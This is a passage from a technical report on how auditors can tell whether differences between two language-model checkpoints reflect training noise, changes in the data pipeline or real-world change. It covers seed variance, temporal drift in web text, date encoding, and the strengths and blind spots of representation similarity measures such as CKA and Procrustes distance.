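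These figures include a correction for sampling noise. If a model's true non-refusal rate on a prompt is 50%, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even two copies of one model would not correlate at exactly 1. The researchers estimated each model's reliability $\rho$ by comparing the rates from its odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then adjusting for the fact that each half had only ten. They then used a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

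$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

In one group of models, this raised the correlation within a pretraining run from 0.932 to 0.985 and the correlation between runs from 0.778 to 0.822. The gap between the two barely changed, so sampling noise does not explain it. Errors by the judge don't seem to explain it either, because the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and still found a gap. The auditor's feature strength $s$ would not need this correction, because measuring a model's activations on a fixed question doesn't involve randomly sampling answers.

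Chang and colleagues found that the data mattered much more for each model's overall rate of failing to refuse. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%.

Both results can hold because correlation doesn't depend on the models' average rates. Suppose one model has non-refusal rates of 20%, 50% and 80% on three prompts. A second model with rates of 10%, 40% and 70% correlates perfectly with the first, although it refuses more often. A third with rates of 80%, 50% and 20% has the same average as the first but a correlation of −1 with it. In the experiment, new data often changed the average rate but had little effect on the pattern across prompts, whereas a new pretraining run changed both.

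The auditor's $s$ is an average over 200 questions, so it resembles the overall rate. A list of the questions on which April is more distrustful than March resembles a profile, and reading a cause into that list would be risky. Profiles in this experiment were so specific to a run that the researchers could use them to match each model to its sibling from the same run, out of 75 runs, without error. With fifty randomly chosen prompts, they still matched 98% correctly. But when they guessed the data recipe of an unfamiliar run from its profile, they were right only 24 times out of 50.

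The overall rate is a better guide to the data, but still a poor one when there is only one model per data recipe. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gives the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average. The difference between two separately pretrained models therefore has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so a change of less than about 10 points would be weak evidence that the data had any effect. The 49% is also uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 70%, and it depends on how different the 25 recipes are. Two consecutive months of web text are probably more alike than those recipes, in which case chance would account for a larger share of the difference between March and April.

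### The same seed can give a different model

Training runs can differ even when the seed is fixed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Training divides these sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware and software, and even between runs on the same machine. The differences are tiny at first but build up during training.

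Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of their models twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. The three versions' profiles correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run, so repeating the seed made the profiles only slightly more similar. The two new versions correlated at only 0.851 with each other, even though they ran on the same hardware and software. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. These results come from repeating one seed of one small model, so the exact figures could well differ for other seeds or models.

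Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) came across the same problem by accident while studying subliminal learning for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's preference, such as a liking for dogs, by training on number sequences with no apparent connection to it. To find out what two models must have in common for this to work, they planned to use three released PolyPythias models that supposedly had the original Pythia's data order but different starting weights. They found from the early checkpoints that, by the first step, a reset had replaced the new starting weights with the original ones. The different seeds seemed to have left only the trace of a single update in the optimizer, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past updates. By the end of training, these models' weights were as far from the original's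 as those of models that had seen the data in another order.

The researchers then retrained the original model from its own seed, using the original version of the software but 8 processors instead of 32. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as well as they did between models trained on data in different orders. A second copy, made with a newer version of the software, behaved even more oddly. The newer version lowers the learning rate on a different schedule, which raised the total learning rate by about 6%. Nobody had chosen this change to the training recipe, and the researchers found it only because some unused weights had shrunk more than they should have. A company that updated its software between March and April could make the same change without knowing it, and its records would list identical settings for both months.

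The evidence on starting weights is mixed. Chang and colleagues found that they had no detectable effect on which prompts a model refuses. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed more easily between Pythia models with the same starting weights. Among OLMo models trained on different text, however, sharing starting weights did not make preferences pass more easily. The effect of starting weights may therefore depend on the model family as well as on what is measured.

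### Why more test questions don't help

Published test scores often come with a confidence interval, and it is tempting to treat any change larger than the interval as real. The interval usually reflects only the choice of questions. Roughly,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs, $\tau$ is the standard deviation between questions and $n$ is the number of questions. The usual interval covers the second term. A longer test makes that term smaller, but it leaves $\sigma$ where it was, and a single checkpoint contains no information about $\sigma$ at all.

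The difference can be large. In the Greek fine-tuning study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The sampling error for a test of that size is ±3.4 points, and the paper estimates that the variation from training is about twice as large. If ±3.4 is a conventional 95% interval, its standard error is about 1.7. Combining that with the standard deviation between seeds, $\sigma$, estimated at 4.4, gives a standard error of about 4.7, so a single run estimates the recipe's average score to within ±9.2 points. With unlimited questions, the interval would still be ±8.6. Even these intervals are optimistic, because three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The largest effect the researchers had been interpreting was 6.3 points, and they calculated that detecting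 it reliably would take about 11 runs of each version.

Other properties of the same three models varied little. All three reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their typical lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The Greek rate was near its maximum and had little room to vary, so the lengths are better evidence that some behaviour is stable when accuracy isn't. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting failures account for part of its low score.

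The usual interval is still valid for estimating how one checkpoint would do on more questions of the same kind. If the auditor's 200 questions give a rise from 1.2 to 1.9 with a small standard error, the April checkpoint represents more distrust than the March one on questions like these, and users will get that checkpoint whether its distrust came from the news or from chance. Run-to-run variation matters when the auditor claims that the April data caused the rise.

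An analysis can also account for variation between runs but ignore variation between test questions. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method accounts for both by repeatedly drawing random samples of the runs and questions and recalculating the result. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, which would normally count as strong evidence of a difference. Resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, which is not convincing evidence.

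Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, based their thresholds on run-to-run variation. They compared 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into units before a model reads it. Repeating every training run would have taken a lot of compute, so they repeated the runs for five tokenizers and pooled the results to estimate $\sigma$. For averages over many languages, they count a difference only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, or roughly $2.8\sigma$. For single languages their threshold is $\sigma$, which is too lenient for comparing two models because, if scores follow a normal distribution, two runs with the same tokenizer would differ by more than $\sigma$ about 48% of the time. In contrast to the Greek result, variation between seeds on a grammar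 test was smaller than the sampling uncertainty for 16 of 24 languages. Which source of error is larger therefore has to be measured for each test.

Starting both versions from the same checkpoint can reduce the noise. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 BERT models on text with swapped pronouns, then compared each model with its earlier version. Average bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the effect was clear (p = 0.001) even though the two groups' scores overlapped. An April model that continues from the March checkpoint has a similar advantage over one trained from scratch. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee low noise. The Greek models all started from the same pretrained model, and their scores still differed by up to 7.7 points.

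### Variation in the internals

Fewer studies have measured how a model's internals vary between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information such as parts of speech, sentiment or topic from a model's activations. The probes did about equally well on every seed, so the runs seem to hold similar amounts of linguistic information. But because the researchers trained new probes for each model, similar scores don't show that the models store this information in the same directions.

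Directions in activation space probably don't carry over between runs that differ only in random seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine runs of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and found that their activations differ by what looks like a random rotation, so a feature dictionary from one run fails on another until someone rotates the activations to match. Chang and colleagues found something similar for refusal in their larger models. They defined a model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Within a pretraining run, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, where 1 means the same direction. Between runs on the same data, the average was −0.02, about what unrelated directions would give. Another run's direction had almost no effect on a model's refusals before a suitable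 rotation, but afterward it had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own direction.

A fairer way to compare separately pretrained models is to measure how strongly each prompt activates each model's own direction, which is the auditor's $v \cdot h(x)$ before averaging. Chang and colleagues did this at one fixed layer and position in the text. Correlations were 0.93 to 0.98 between models from the same run and 0.42 to 0.67 between models from different runs. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations averaged 0.40, compared with 0.17 for the refusals themselves, so at that layer and position the internals varied more from run to run than the behaviour did.

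The gap depended heavily on the layer and position they measured. It shrank to 0.10 when they used the layer and position that worked best for each model, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.86 across all the combinations they tried. An auditor therefore can't use a noise estimate from another layer, or from a behavioural test, to decide whether a rise from 1.2 to 1.9 is unusual. The auditor needs to take the same measurement on the repeated runs, with the same questions and at the same layer. Those runs take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

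## How does a changed world show up in a retrained model?

A change in the world can alter a model's weights only through the model's training data. Thomas and colleagues measured how much web text changes from year to year and how those changes affect models. In all three of their collections, the text moves almost steadily away from its 2013 state. Documents get longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects shifts. The researchers also used another model to represent each document's meaning as a list of numbers, and they tracked the average for each year. Within a single collection, this average eventually moved about as far as the averages of two differently filtered collections were apart in 2013.

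They then trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year's text. Every model started from scratch and had the same recipe and the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss, or prediction error, of the model from year $s$ on held-out text from year $t$. The excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

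If $s = 2014$ and $t = 2022$, the first term is the 2014 model's error on text from 2022, and the second is the 2022 model's error on the same text. If these were 3.2 and 3.0 (invented numbers), the excess loss would be 0.2. We subtract the second term because some years' text is harder for any model to predict.

Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between them. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year, so a 2014 model generally has more trouble with 2022 text than a 2022 model has with 2014 text. This is probably because a 2022 crawl still collects many pages from 2014. The researchers used only one seed, so the result for any single pair of years is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a trend that appears in all three collections.

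Some subjects change faster than others. When the researchers continued training their models on biomedical papers, training on the most recent year always gave the best results on the following year's papers. With arXiv preprints, the most recent year was best in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

### Wider coverage can look like a changed world

Excess loss can't distinguish a change in the world from a change in the pipeline. Each year's test text comes from the same crawls as that year's training text, so the loss rises whether people started writing about new things or the crawler started visiting new sites.

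The 2017 jump in Common Crawl's coverage is the clearest example of how a change in data collection can look like a change in the world. For its January crawl that year, Common Crawl added every page it could reach within two links of the top million domains on Alexa's web-traffic ranking. Soon afterwards it added another 600 million addresses close to the home pages of 8 million highly ranked hosts. Someone who compared a model trained on 2016 text with one trained on 2017 text would probably find many differences in subject matter, and could attribute to the news differences that came from the wider crawl.

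Thomas and colleagues chose collections with different filters to tell whether a trend came from one filter. They also found that the filters' quality scores were nearly constant in most years. These checks make the filters an unlikely cause, but they barely test whether the crawler caused the trend, because all three collections draw on the same archive. Agreement between datasets is weak evidence of a change in the world if the datasets share a source.

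An auditor who has the text could repeat the comparison using only websites that appear in both years' crawls. This would remove most of the effect of wider coverage, but it would also remove any real change that took the form of new websites.

### AI-written text since 2022

The web has also changed because language models now write a good part of it. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the two collections that extend past 2022. The estimated share of AI text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The other trends began years earlier, so AI text can't have started them, though it may have sped them up.

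*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful estimate, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Detectors flag some human writing as AI writing and miss some AI writing, so the researchers estimated both error rates and corrected for them. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

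This is a real change in the world, but how much of it reaches a model also depends on the pipeline. On the sites with the fewest links from other important sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites. Even if the web stayed the same, a crawler that shifted a tenth of its pages from the best-connected sites to the least-connected ones would raise the AI share by about 1.6 percentage points, more than two months' growth at the recent rate.

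### Where a model keeps the date

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models have at least two versions of the current year, which they acquire at different stages of training. Newer training text may therefore not update a model's sense of the present all at once.

The researchers call one of these the associative year and measure it through verb tense. They give the model the words "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities of past forms, such as "was", with those of present and future forms, such as "is" and "will". They repeat this for many years, and the associative year is the first one for which the past forms are less likely. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, it differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, based on how well a model predicts text with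 known dates, was off by 2.71 years. The declarative year is the model's answer when asked what year it is. Before the small model OLMo2-1B was trained to follow instructions, its answers to ten versions of this question had a standard deviation of 15 years. After that training, all ten answers were 2023.

The two years also seem to depend on different internal mechanisms. In the larger OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction, at the last token of the year, that controls the choice of tense across many layers. When they replaced its value with one from a different year, the tense usually changed to match. They found no consistent mechanism for the declarative year, because the parts of the network that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

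No method reliably moved both years together:

| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the year in the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), after training with such prompts | Correct for 94.6% of 351 target years | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on data with every year shifted | Within a year of all eight targets | Exact for one target, near 2020 for most others |
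| Editing the weights that link years to tenses | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

These figures are for versions of OLMo2-1B. Prompting worked better on some larger models, but even in the best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, it moved the associative year correctly for only 53.3% of the targets.

An auditor who asks the March and April checkpoints for the date may therefore learn only that the company edited the system prompt or the fine-tuning data. The tense test is more informative about the pretraining text, but a pipeline change can also change its result. OLMo2-1B's associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 partway through pretraining, when its developers switched from a large web collection to a smaller, curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often years and tenses occurred together in both collections and found a similar shift, so the choice of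 text probably moved the model's "now" by two years.

### Facts that have changed since training

Suppose the election commission gets a new chair after the March checkpoint's training data end. The checkpoint will probably still name the old chair, and may do so with complete confidence. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign in the activations that such an answer is out of date. They collected 1,342 facts with dated histories, such as who leads a government or coaches a team. For each of six models, they labelled a fact as outdated if the correct answer had changed since the model's cutoff date. They then trained a probe to find a direction that separates the outdated facts from the rest.

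The probe scored a question about an outdated fact higher than a question about an unchanged fact 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods designed to detect uncertainty or falsehood did so 49% to 56% of the time on average, which is about chance. The probe's direction was also nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty.

A model can't have read about events after its training data end, so the probe must rely on indirect clues. One clue is how often a job changes hands. A formula that uses only the rate of past changes ranked 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the probe on the same questions. The researchers also gave two models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher in at least 97.5% of comparisons.

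This second test rules out the wording of the questions as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, and most pairs were of models from different companies. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish which aspects of training produce the signal. The amount of dated text seems to matter, since the probe did much better on facts that often appear with dates in a large pretraining collection than on facts that rarely do. A pipeline change that removed dated news pages might therefore weaken the signal even if the facts stayed the same.

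The probe could help the auditor find questions in the probe set whose answers depend on old facts, before anyone interprets a changed answer as value drift.

### Changing the period and nothing else

To measure the effect of a period, researchers can train models on text from different periods and keep everything else the same. An early version of this idea appears in Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned Google's T5 on text from a single year or month and subtracted the original weights, which gives what they call a time vector:

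$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after training on period $t$. Vectors for nearby years were more similar than vectors for distant ones. The researchers also averaged the vectors for the first and last years and added the result to the original weights, which gave a model suited to the years in between. On a test of predicting political affiliation in those years, the first-year and last-year models scored 0.69 and 0.70 out of 1, the averaged model scored 0.78, and models trained on the year being tested scored 0.83.

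If the auditor subtracts a March vector from an April vector, the original weights cancel and only $\theta_{\text{Apr}} - \theta_{\text{Mar}}$ is left, so the subtraction adds nothing to an ordinary comparison of weights. The experiment is useful because both models have the same starting point and recipe, though the difference still includes noise from the two training runs.

Nylund and colleagues also found that a model trained on one month's news did relatively well on news from the same month in other years. Some of the difference between March and April checkpoints may therefore recur every spring. An auditor could check for this by comparing the previous year's March and April checkpoints.

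Fine-tuning has a drawback here, because the original model was already trained on text from many periods. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by training six models from scratch, each on a different two-year slice of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about a given year, the system combines the models' predictions, leaving out any model trained on later text. The best combination averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the text. The six models are also not perfectly matched, since the slices ranged from 8.7 billion to 24.8 billion tokens. Thomas and colleagues' yearly models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, are better for isolating the effect of the period.

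Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built models for financial research that are trained on no text from after a given date. They trained on web text in chronological order and saved a checkpoint at the end of each year. The 2024 checkpoint has therefore seen newer text than the 2017 checkpoint, but it has also been trained on seven more years of text, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the extra training for an effect of the newer text.

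Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight of these checkpoints to score how much a model's performance on a test question depends on the crawl year. For each question and its correct answer, they divided the standard deviation of the loss across the eight checkpoints by the average loss. One high-scoring question was about what makes a meteoroid a meteorite (it hits the surface of a planet), a definition that did not change between 2017 and 2024. Su and colleagues note that a high score measures variation between the models, and that crawl years show when someone collected a page, not when a fact arose.

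Kelly and colleagues also found that other models, trained on different collections, did better on the high-scoring questions by the end of training in 34 of 36 comparisons. They interpret the score as a sign of how consistently knowledge appears across years of web text. But the order of training is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. If a question gets easier with more training, its loss will vary across their checkpoints, and other models will also improve on it late in training. Separating the two explanations would require yearly models with equal amounts of training.

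### When a model changes its own training data

All of these experiments use existing text, which training a new model cannot change. But a deployed assistant's answers affect what users write back and which answers they reward, and the company may train the next checkpoint on the results. Cursor deliberately trains Composer this way. With such training, the April data $D_1$ depend partly on the March checkpoint, so the world and the model no longer vary independently.

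Suppose a batch of critical news stories in the March training data raises the assistant's distrust score by 1 point. Users notice and correct the assistant, and in April the company trains on these conversations, which lowers the score by 1.5 points. A score that would otherwise have been 10 ends at 9.5.

The auditor wants to know what the critical stories did, and removes them from the March data. There are two ways to continue:

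- The auditor can reuse the April conversations as they are. They still contain the corrections, so the score ends at 8.5, and the stories appear to have raised it by 1 point.
- The auditor can deploy the altered model and collect new conversations. Users now have nothing to correct, so the score ends at 10, and the stories turn out to have lowered it by 0.5 points.

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) calls the first method replay and the second intervention. For small changes, the total effect of a training example is its average effect with the later data held fixed, plus the effect it has by changing the later data. Replay leaves out the second part. Rege proves that the two methods can give answers with opposite signs even for a simple learner that chooses between two options twice and adjusts its preference after each reward.

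Rege also proves that a more thorough replay doesn't solve the problem. An auditor could know how the altered model would respond to every possible set of later data, and how likely each set was under the original model, and still be unable to work out the total effect, because they wouldn't know how people would have behaved towards the altered model.

Logged data can be enough under stricter conditions. The model must influence later data only through its own choices, the auditor must know the probability of each choice, and the original model must have had some chance of making every choice the altered model would make. The auditor can then give more weight to the logged events the altered model would have made more likely. A recommendation system that picks from a fixed list might nearly meet these conditions, but a chatbot probably doesn't, because people's questions depend on the answers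 they have had. Replay is also a good approximation when the learning rate is small and the model keeps a reasonable chance of making each choice.

The four-combination experiment with old and new data and recipes has a similar limit. It can still measure how the April data affect a model, but it can't show how much of that effect came from events in the world and how much from the March checkpoint's influence on its users. A company could find out by giving a random group of users a different checkpoint and comparing the conversations. If the groups differ only in their checkpoint, differences in their conversations beyond chance are due to the checkpoint and not the news.

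The company can't run that experiment on the public web, where other companies' models also contribute text. Visokay and colleagues point out that older models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones through this text, and a feature dictionary learned from earlier text may fit the newer models less well. AI text can also reach an assistant through search, without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of models that retrieve AI-written documents, ran a detector on the web pages that ChatGPT cited and reports that the share classified as AI-generated rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June.

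## What do representation similarity scores detect, and what do they miss?

A similarity score reduces the difference between two checkpoints' activations at one layer to a single number. It needs only the two models and a probe set, so the auditor can compute it before training a feature dictionary or choosing a direction to look for.

### From activations to a score

Suppose the layer has 4,096 neurons. The auditor runs the 200 election questions through the March checkpoint and records the activations in a table $X$, with a row for each question and a column for each neuron. The April checkpoint gives a second table, $Y$, with the questions in the same order. Before comparing the tables, researchers normally subtract each column's average, so that each entry shows how far a neuron's activation on one question is from its average over all 200.

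Models trained separately arrange their dimensions differently, so subtracting one model's table of representations from the other's would make no sense. A similarity score therefore has to ignore at least some rearrangements of the dimensions.

Of these scores, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores the most differences between checkpoints. The auditor finds a weighted sum of March's neurons and a weighted sum of April's neurons that are as correlated as possible across the questions. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. The auditor then repeats this with new pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions are left. The score is the average of the correlations. Because the auditor can choose any weights, the score stays the same under any reversible linear mixing of the neurons, even one that stretches a single direction a thousandfold.

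That freedom makes CCA useless when the probe set is small. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score with this property cannot distinguish layers that have at least as many neurons as the probe set has inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 200 questions, some weighted sum of the neurons will fit almost any pattern across the questions, so any two models would get a nearly perfect score. The variant SVCCA first discards the directions in which a layer's activity varies least. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

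Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For every pair of questions, the auditor multiplies the two rows of $X$ entry by entry and adds up the products, which measures how similarly the March model represents the two questions. This gives a 200-by-200 table of similarities. April gives another, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. In its linear form,

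$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if someone rotates the activations, reorders the neurons or multiplies everything by the same factor, but it does change if some directions stretch more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because the largest directions tend to be similar in networks trained from different starting weights, so their sizes carry information.

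The orthogonal Procrustes distance is an older method. The auditor scales both tables to the same total size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared differences that remain:

$$d = \min_{R}\lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

Here $R$ is a rotation or reflection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. After the scaling, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

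### What happens when a small component disappears

The questions' activations vary more along some directions than others. Researchers call these directions principal components and rank them by variance. Suppose a layer has just two. The first has a variance of 10 and separates long questions from short ones. The second has a variance of 1 and separates questions that the model treats with distrust from the rest. In April the second component is gone. Up to a common factor, $X^\top X$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and $Y^\top Y$ has 10 and 0, so

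$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10^2}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\times 10} \approx 0.995$$

The model has lost everything that depended on the second component, but CKA has fallen by only half a percentage point. This is because the formula squares the variances, which turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1.

| Score | Changes it ignores | If nothing changed | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Any reversible linear mixing | 1 | 0.5 |
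| Linear CKA | Rotation, reordering, uniform rescaling | 1 | 0.995 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reordering, uniform rescaling | 0 | 0.093 |

Many language models are more lopsided than this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, although in others it takes hundreds of components to account for that much. In all five models that *LastOPD* (2026) measured, the largest channel was 32 to 83 times as active as the median one. Small changes spread over many directions are also hard to detect. According to *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), CKA falls with the square of a small change in the activations, so halving the change reduces the drop to about a quarter.

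One remedy is to remove the dominant dimensions before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five with the highest variance, and *LastOPD* repeats its comparison without the top 1% of channels. In the two-component example, removing the first component would expose the loss of the second. But how many dimensions to remove is a judgement call, and an auditor who tries several numbers should report all the results.

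Worse, these scores would miss the auditor's finding entirely if the distrust feature had risen by the same 0.7 on every question. Subtracting the column averages would remove the rise, so CKA would be exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance exactly 0, even though the model had become more distrustful.

Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, show a similar blind spot with recordings of brain activity. When they shifted each person's data to a common centre, a classifier's accuracy at recognising people from single recordings fell from 96% to chance. Their measure of how each person's brain activity differed between tasks changed only by rounding error. A score cannot detect changes that its formula ignores, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that nothing changed unless the auditor knows which changes those are.

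### Testing the scores on BERT

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a similarity score should show little difference between models that differ only in their random seed, and a large difference when a model loses an ability.

For the first requirement, they compared pairs of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed seemed to matter more than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA did much better, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

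For the second, the researchers took one layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the score exceeded the average difference between two seeds. They also trained a probe to read from the remaining activations whether a film review was positive or negative. With the full layer the probe was right 80% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The results for the last layer were:

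| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered a difference larger than seed noise, more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing had gone.

The first requirement is less obviously right than the second. Models with different seeds can behave differently, as the experiments on refusals and social bias found, so a score that separates them may be detecting a real difference in behaviour. Ding and colleagues tested this on 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, whose accuracy varied widely on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut. They compared the other models with the most accurate one and checked whether larger differences in activations went with larger differences in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.57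 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in behaviour.

On two harder tests, with models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, no score had a correlation above 0.25. These results suggest that similarity on ordinary inputs can be a poor guide to behaviour on unusual ones, which matters to an auditor because value drift may appear only on unusual prompts.

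Procrustes was the most consistent of the three scores, but later work hasn't identified a single best measure. *ReSi* (2024) ran six tests on 24 similarity measures, using graph, language and vision models, and presents its results as guidance for choosing a measure for a given use. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, calls the performance of these measures "very task-dependent".

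### Large changes in the score, little change in behaviour

The opposite error is also possible. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single input's activations far enough can make CKA collapse, even if every other input stays where it was. If one of $n$ inputs moves further and further away, CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

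where $\hat{x}$ is that input's original activations, the bar denotes an average over the probe set and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. For a typical question out of 200 and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is $5/199$, or about 0.025. The other 199 questions could be represented exactly as before. If the next layer ignores the direction of the movement, the model's answers don't change either.

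Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to produce CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original's. They could make all of its layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. These changes were deliberate, and the researchers say that some of the changes they study may not occur in many applications. Similar overall accuracy could also hide changed answers on particular images. Still, the researchers advise particular caution when it is unknown how a model was produced, as is often the case for outside auditors.

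It is possible to alter a network's weights without affecting its outputs at all, and comparisons of weights are especially vulnerable to this. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, give a simple example with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, separated by a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive $b$,

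$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x) = (b^{-1}W_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bW_1x)$$

With $b = 10$, the sum of the squared weights in the first layer grows a hundredfold, but every output stays the same. Any measure based on the size of a layer's weights can therefore take almost any value for the same model.

The rewriting multiplies all the activations between the two layers by $b$, which CKA ignores. But one can also rescale each neuron separately and undo that in the next layer. Suppose the two components from the earlier example are single neurons, and someone multiplies the second by $\sqrt{10}$ so that both have a variance of 10. The outputs don't change, but CKA between the old and new activations is

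$$\frac{10^2+10}{\sqrt{101}\times\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.77$$

A larger drop in CKA doesn't mean a more important change. A harmless rewriting lowers CKA to 0.77, while the complete loss of the second component left it at 0.995. CCA has an advantage here, since it ignores more kinds of differences and would give the harmless rewriting a perfect 1.

Large language models also allow such rewritings. In many of them, one can rotate the activations that pass between layers and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, as some compression methods do. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, used rotations like these to test a measurement that counts how many components of a layer stand out from noise. The method shuffles each neuron's values separately to estimate how much variance the components would have if the neurons were unrelated,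 then counts the real components that have more. A rotation doesn't change the variances of the real components, but it does change those of the shuffled ones, so the count can change. In the control that isolates this effect, 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed.

In the full procedure, a rotation typically changed the counts by only 2, from a median of 39. But Karasan used the counts to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and in the median comparison rotation flipped 26% of these judgements. Repeating the shuffle with a new seed flipped none of 1,200 judgements. Scores computed from the similarities between inputs, as CKA is, changed only by rounding error after a rotation and worked about as well for judging the passages.

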